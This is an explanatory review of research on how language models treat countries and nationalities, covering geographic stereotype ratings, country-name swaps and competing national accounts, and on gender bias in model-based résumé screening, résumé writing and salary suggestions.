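
Assistants write much more politely about nationalities than GPT-2 did. In *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write 4,680 texts in English and Chinese about the people of 195 countries, and most were positive. When the English prompt simply asked what we know about a people, a classifier labelled 68% to 75% of the texts as positive in their regard for them and at most 5% as negative.

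The share of negative texts depended heavily on the prompt. When ChatGPT was asked in English what stereotypes people have about a nationality, 76% to 78% of its texts were negative. It may simply have been answering the question, since many of the stereotypes people hold are negative.

Zhu and colleagues then had human experts pick the friendliest and most offensive text in each set of four Chinese texts about stereotypes. Texts about richer, happier and more developed countries tended to be friendlier, while those about African countries tended to be more offensive. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a subtle bias in ChatGPT, but an accurate summary of common stereotypes could produce the same ranking. The answers to the neutral question would have been a better test, but the experts didn't compare those.

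Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, made a clearer distinction between knowledge and stereotype. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of about 2,000 places, and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 on three types of topic:

- Topics with official data, such as infant mortality and rainfall.
- Sensitive topics, such as how moral or attractive the residents are.
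- Topics that should barely vary by place, such as the residents' body temperature.

The models mostly agreed on the sensitive topics, giving lower ratings to much of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia. They agreed little on topics like body temperature, so they don't simply rate some places higher on everything. The table compares their ratings with real infant mortality and survival, used here as a measure of living conditions.

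| Model | Infant mortality ratings and real mortality | Morality ratings and infant survival | Intelligence ratings and infant survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The figures are rank correlations. The first column reflects real knowledge, because a model should rate infant mortality as high in places where it is high. The second column can't be defended this way, because high infant mortality is no evidence that residents are less moral.

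A correlation can be high even if the ratings barely differ. Manvi and colleagues therefore multiplied the correlation by how much the ratings varied and by the square of the share of questions the model answered. On this score, Gemini Pro was the most biased (0.54), and GPT-4 Turbo (0.10) and Llama 2 (0.09) were the least.

GPT-4 Turbo still had the association internally. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the rating it wrote. This raised the correlation for morality from 0.10 to 0.55. The differences between places were too small to change most of its written answers.

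A forced choice can make such small differences visible. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini in 2025 to make 20.3 million comparisons, such as whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that the answers systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. According to Euronews (2026), ChatGPT also tended to rank countries higher when it had more information about them. Frequency might explain this, but rich countries also get more coverage, so wealth could explain it equally well. The model had to name one of the two places, so the results can't show what it would write if it could decline.

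### The same evidence with a different country

A test can exclude the effect of real conditions in a country by giving the model all the evidence it needs and changing only the country's name. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu tested 16 open-weight models this way in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (January 2026). GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. In one sentence, a country announces an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

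The models labelled sentences for tone, diplomatic credibility, breaches of international law and resilience in humanitarian crises. For each sentence, the researchers converted the probabilities of the labels into a number, with higher values for more favourable labels, and then calculated

score = (value for this country − average for all countries) / standard deviation across countries

They averaged this over sentences, tasks, models, prompts and languages.

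| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +0.62 | North Korea | −1.26 |
| Denmark | +0.60 | Gaza Strip | −1.01 |
| Norway | +0.58 | Syria | −0.91 |
| Switzerland | +0.58 | Russia | −0.54 |
| Finland | +0.56 | Venezuela | −0.53 |

Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053, a gap of 1.94 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The pattern also depended on the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. Associations between a country and particular subjects can explain this difference, but a single overall association with "good" or "bad" can't.

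These scores don't measure how often the country's name changed a label. Because the formula divides by the variation between countries, a shift from 98% to 97% confidence could produce a large score if the other countries varied even less. Elbouanani and colleagues checked their artificial sentences against real text for politicians, parties, companies and news sources and found good agreement, but they didn't do this check for countries.

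Base models showed the same general pattern as post-trained ones, which suggests that much of it comes from pretraining. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that post-training reduces the bias. The size of the reduction is uncertain because they report the same two averages, 0.346 and 0.432, for this comparison and for a different one about consistency between languages.

Country names also affect how models describe data. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, removed the country names from 100 charts and had six models describe and give an opinion on each chart 60 times, each time as if it showed data from a different country. GPT-4o-mini treated the fluctuations in one chart as progress for Switzerland and as a crisis for South Sudan. In another case, it presented a falling birth rate as good for the Netherlands and bad for Chad.

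Two other models rated the tone of all 36,000 responses from 1 to 10. Mahbub and colleagues then tested each of the 1,770 pairs of countries for a significant difference in ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, ratings differed significantly in 44.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 14.6% for Qwen2-VL. About 5% would be significant by chance. Ratings also differed significantly between responses to rich countries' charts and responses to poor countries' charts for four of the six models, but not for Gemini or Qwen.

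The percentages count how many differences the test could detect, not how large they were. Asking for an opinion also gives a model some reason to consider the country. The same unemployment rate could have different consequences in South Sudan than in Switzerland, because South Sudan's government can offer much less support. But this difference wouldn't justify calling a mostly falling unemployment rate "alarming", as Gemini did for South Sudan after praising the same chart for Australia.

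A country's name can affect writing that has nothing to do with countries. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, June 2026) tested five models by telling them where the user lived and then giving them general requests. When a user in Kyrgyzstan asked Llama 3.1-8B for a sentence with certain vowel sounds, it wrote about residents of Bishkek and a rug market. Llama referred to the user's location in 31.7% of responses when the location was in both the system prompt and a user profile, compared with 0.04% when it had no location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.8% to 16% of responses, depending on where the location appeared.

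This resembles the cosmetics store that made a passer-by more likely to be a woman. But Col and Chan counted only explicit references to the place, so they can't tell whether the added details were stereotypes. National income and internet use didn't predict how often a country came up, and countries in Oceania came up most. Mentioning a country therefore seems to be a different effect from describing it badly.

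### Choosing between two nations' accounts

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models adopt a national viewpoint. They collected 109 historical events, each involving two countries from among the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave a model a neutral description and both countries' accounts, unlabelled. The model could choose one account, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong.

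GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over China's 81% of the time and over the Soviet Union's 76% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine its viewpoint. Llama 4 Maverick often answered that both accounts were equally correct.

To test whether the models were responding to the countries' names, Salnikov and colleagues labelled the accounts and then swapped the labels. For events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini rejected both accounts 43% of the time with swapped labels and never without labels. The model seems to have detected the mismatch, so its earlier choices can't have come from the names alone.

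A preference for American accounts isn't necessarily a bias, because one country's account of an event may be more accurate than the other's. The study did not independently assess which account was better. Language models also wrote some of the descriptions and viewpoints, which could have made other models more likely to favor some accounts, although the researchers checked and edited the text.

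### Telling the causes apart

Each of these designs can answer part of the question of why a model describes a country badly.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, different country name | The name affects an answer that it shouldn't affect | How the model learned the association |
| Ratings and official data | The model knows about real conditions | Why it extends them to topics such as morality |
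| Same nationality, models in different languages | Differences that real conditions can't explain | Whether the languages differ in coverage or in viewpoint |
| Two nations' accounts of one event | The model prefers one viewpoint | Whether that account is more accurate |
| Model and its training text | The model follows the tone of the text | Whether the text describes the country fairly |

Swapping names can show that a model's answer is unjustified, but the association behind the answer may still come from accurate text. For example, a model may have learned from true reports that Syria was at war, then wrongly used this to judge an unrelated sentence about Syria's credibility.

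To isolate the effect of skewed coverage, researchers would need to compare countries with similar conditions but different coverage. They could record how many years each country has spent at war and what share of its mentions in the training text are about war. If that share predicted the model's answers even among countries with similar numbers of years at war, skewed coverage would be the more likely cause. None of these studies made that comparison.

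### Correcting the tone with a prompt

The simplest correction is to add a positive word to the prompt. Venkit and colleagues put "hopeful" or "hard-working" before the nationality, and the average tone score of GPT-2's stories about low-income countries rose from 0.09 to 0.38. South Sudan's score rose from −0.73 to 0.17, almost the same as that of news articles about the country. But France's score rose from 0.38 to 0.67, well above the 0.50 of its articles, and the United Kingdom's score moved even further from that of its articles. The positive word probably made all the stories more cheerful without removing what GPT-2 had learned about each country.

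Mahbub and colleagues tried something similar with the charts by adding a sentence about how hard the country was working to improve. The table shows the percentage of country pairs with a significant difference in tone.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | 24.2% |
| Phi-3.5 | 28.3% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.5% | 37.2% |
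| Qwen2-VL | 14.6% | 20.6% |

The sentence made the differences less common in four models and more common in the other two. The chart also doesn't support the sentence's claim, so adding it could replace an unfairly negative description with an unfairly positive one.

Asking for fairness may not help either. When Salnikov and colleagues told the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini's preference for American accounts over Chinese ones rose from 81% to 83%. When they told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time. The models could evidently change viewpoint when the instruction named one, but a general request for fairness doesn't specify what a fair answer would be.

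Leaving out the country's name might work better for tasks where the country is irrelevant. A program could have the model describe an unlabelled chart and then add the name afterwards, so that the name couldn't affect the description. This wouldn't work for questions about the country itself, which the model has to answer from what it has learned.

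## Gender associations in simulated hiring

A model that links "mechanic" with "he" won't necessarily reject a woman who applies for a mechanic's job, because her training and experience are much better evidence of her ability than her gender. Researchers test whether the association affects decisions by having models judge job applications, most of them invented. If it does, the model could cause allocative harm, such as unfairly denying women jobs, as well as produce stereotyped text.

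### Recognising occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, an influential early study, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) collected nearly 400,000 biographies from the web. They removed the sentence that stated each person's job, then trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations the person had from the remaining text.

The classifiers generally made more errors on women in mostly male occupations and on men in mostly female ones. Removing names, pronouns and other openly gendered words narrowed these gaps but didn't close them.

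Such errors can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 15% of surgeons are women, and that a recruiting program recognises 70% of the male surgeons but only 55% of the female ones. Women then make up 12% of the surgeons it finds.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their classifiers only for this task, so the results don't show how a general assistant would judge applicants. They did find that removing gendered words from a text doesn't remove all signs of gender.

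### How proxy words carry an association

A *proxy word* appears more often in text about one gender but doesn't itself refer to gender. If most of the surgeons in a classifier's training data are men, the classifier may treat words common in their biographies as signs of a surgeon. It will then be less likely to recognise a female surgeon whose biography has fewer of these words, even if it isn't given her gender.

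A model can also use proxy words to infer gender. Suppose four words are each 1.5 times as common in women's résumés as in men's, and that they occur independently. If half the applicants are women, a résumé with all four words is about five times as likely to come from a woman as from a man, a probability of 84%.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names. The models identified the applicant's gender with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980.

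 An F1 score combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect. Adding details to the résumés step by step showed which of them mattered:

| Details in the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.980 |

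People did about as well, scoring 0.96 when they saw all the details. The researchers added these details to signal identity, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

Human employers may also respond to gendered language. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes earlier research in which women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for mostly male jobs.

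### Changing only the applicant's gender

Researchers isolate the effect of gender on hiring decisions by making copies of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name or stated gender. They ask a model to score each copy, recommend whether to interview the applicant, or suggest a salary. Any consistent difference in the responses must come from the name or stated gender. Economists have long used the same design with real employers in *correspondence studies*.

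For yes-or-no decisions, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) calculates the gap in percentage points as

gap = 100 × [P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)]

GPT-3.5-turbo's acceptance rate was 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the model gave both applicants the same answer in about 95% of them.

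### When models write the résumés too

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, so gender could affect the outcome when a résumé is written and again when it is evaluated. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested both steps.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender and kept the other conditions the same.

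The women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues or take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time, so the models had written gender into the descriptions. As with probes of a model's activations, the classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that a model judging the résumé uses this information.

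*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no such broad difference in German résumés written by models. It counted "agentic" words, which express traits such as ambition, and "communal" words, which express traits such as warmth. Men's and women's résumés had similar numbers of both. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used résumés in different languages and a classifier can also use words that are on neither list.

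In the PNAS study, the models gave women about 2.7% fewer points than men in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, the models favored them by about the same amount. Across all occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

Part of the gap came from the judging, since changing only the stated gender on a résumé could change its score. The wording the models chose for men and women also contributed.

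A cutoff can make a small difference in scores matter more. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, men average 70 and women 68, and only applicants above 80 get an interview. About 16% of the men and 11.5% of the women will pass, so a woman's chances are over a quarter lower. In the study's hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in occupations where women hold under 10% of the jobs.

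When told the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower on average for women. This is about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and the difference reached about $186 in occupations with an especially large pay gap. When a name indicated the gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in these occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

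Instructing the models was a poor way to correct the bias. Antipov reports that asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Telling the models to favour women had far too strong an effect. It changed scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, an outside expert in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). When the models were given detailed information about an applicant's education and experience, they wrote less stereotyped résumés but were still biased when they judged them.

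*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the same project, reached a different conclusion. It studied how models write and screen CVs, and a summary on Elass's CV states that the models discriminated against women. The conclusion may have changed because the later version tested newer models or a different mix of occupations.

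### How opposite gaps cancel in an average

The invented figures below show how a model can give men and women the same average score and still treat them differently. Each figure is a woman's score minus the score of a man with the same résumé.

| | Mechanic | Accountant | Nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Model B | −1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

Model A has no gender gap on average, but it puts women at a disadvantage as mechanics and men at a disadvantage as nurses. Model B has the same contrast between jobs but favours women by one point on average. It still puts them at a disadvantage as mechanics.

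The choice of jobs can also determine an audit's result. An audit of model A would find an average gap of −1.2 if it covered eight jobs like mechanic and two like nurse, and +1.2 if the proportions were reversed. Carrasco Farré recommends that audits of hiring systems report each occupation separately, which avoids this problem.

### Why the audits disagree

Carrasco Farré suggests that such cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also used different models, tasks and signals of gender.

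Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, had models match résumés to job descriptions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, and An, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the scores models gave to résumés. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises An and Huang's study, which covered five models. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models for race & gender*, had models rate application materials. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Me or Not?*, asked models several rounds of questions about who suited an occupation.

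| Audit | Task | Main result for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to jobs | Mostly favoured men |
| Wang and colleagues | Score résumés | Bias against men |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score résumés | Favoured women, but put Black men at a disadvantage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer questions about occupations | Stereotypes in all models, with different preferences |
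| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate applications | Slightly favoured women |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Favoured women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Answer yes or no | Ten models favoured women, one favoured men, two had no clear gap |

The last audit tested all thirteen models in the same way, so it shows how much the gender gap depends on the model. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one to favour men. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.12 and Gemma-4-31B by 0.18. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. Cancellation between occupations can't explain why different models gave opposite results on the same test.

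The way an audit indicates gender can also affect its results, as GPT 5.4's salary recommendations show. A name also suggests race, age and social class, whereas an explicit statement of gender may prompt a model to be careful about discrimination. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that GPT-3.5's salary results differed significantly between the titles "Mrs." and "Ms."

In an early test of ChatGPT, *Computer says 'no'* (2023) found gender bias only for some occupations and working hours. The pattern resembled the results of field experiments with human recruiters, who disadvantaged women in better-paid, mostly male jobs and men in lower-paid, mostly female ones. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found an exception in a test of CV screening for Mexico, which showed a preference for women as chief financial officers.

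Wilson and Caliskan's results don't fully fit the pattern either. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports 27 tests across three models and nine occupations. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% of the tests, women's names in 11.1%, and neither in 37%. The gaps didn't necessarily follow the share of men and women in each occupation.

The task may explain why these models favoured men. They ranked résumés by how closely each résumé's vector matched a job description, without writing an answer. Post-training that teaches an assistant to carefully answer questions about gender might have little effect on such a ranking.

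Making a model choose between applicants can also make a small preference look large. Suppose a model would score a woman 7.01 and an equally qualified man 7.00. The difference is negligible if it scores them separately, but if it must always pick the higher-scoring applicant, it will choose the woman every time. The models Rozado tested gave women only slightly higher scores when they rated CVs one at a time. Most of them tended to choose whichever candidate came first, so a comparison needs to present each pair in both orders.

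A model may favour women in one task and men in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted more women than men in the yes-or-no test, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* found that a DeepSeek model suggested higher salaries for men. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek. Changing the instructions cut the salary gap by about half in DeepSeek, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so a gap measured with one prompt may be different with another.

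### Pretraining or post-training?

These audits can show that gender changed a decision, but not where the model learned to treat men and women differently. None of them compared the decisions with word counts in the model's training text.

Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that the general preference for women comes from post-training meant to correct bias, though they say the cause is unclear. That explanation would fit the shift toward female characters in stories. The contrast between occupations could still come from pretraining, where "mechanic" appears more often with "he" and "nurse" with "she". A model could have both the general preference and the contrast, like model B in the invented example.

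The contrast could also come from facts about the workforce, or from text about hiring itself. Fuentes and Mueller changed a model's hiring decisions by steering its activations, but that doesn't show how the model learned to make them either.

Olmo 3 would allow a better test because its training stages and data are public. Researchers could give the model the same résumés and prompt at every stage. They could compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of written answers, since a base model may not answer coherently. If the base model already showed the contrast between occupations and post-training only raised women's scores across all jobs, the contrast and the overall increase would probably have different causes. To test the role of word counts directly, researchers would also have to edit the training text and retrain the model.

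### Evidence from real applicants

A search found no field study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how gender bias in language models' résumé screening affects real applicants' chances of being hired. *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions* (2025) is a relevant field experiment on a job platform, but its registration contains no results.

Older field evidence on a different kind of AI tool is more encouraging for women. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) describes two field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector. Using AI narrowed the gender gap in completed applications, and showing human evaluators the AI's scores closed a gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women.

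Simulations with fixed résumés also leave out whether people choose to apply. In a preregistered experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, AI assessment deterred less competitive candidates. Less competitive women received the strongest evaluations when AI alone judged them, but they applied least often. An employer could therefore use a model that scores women fairly and still receive fewer applications from them.
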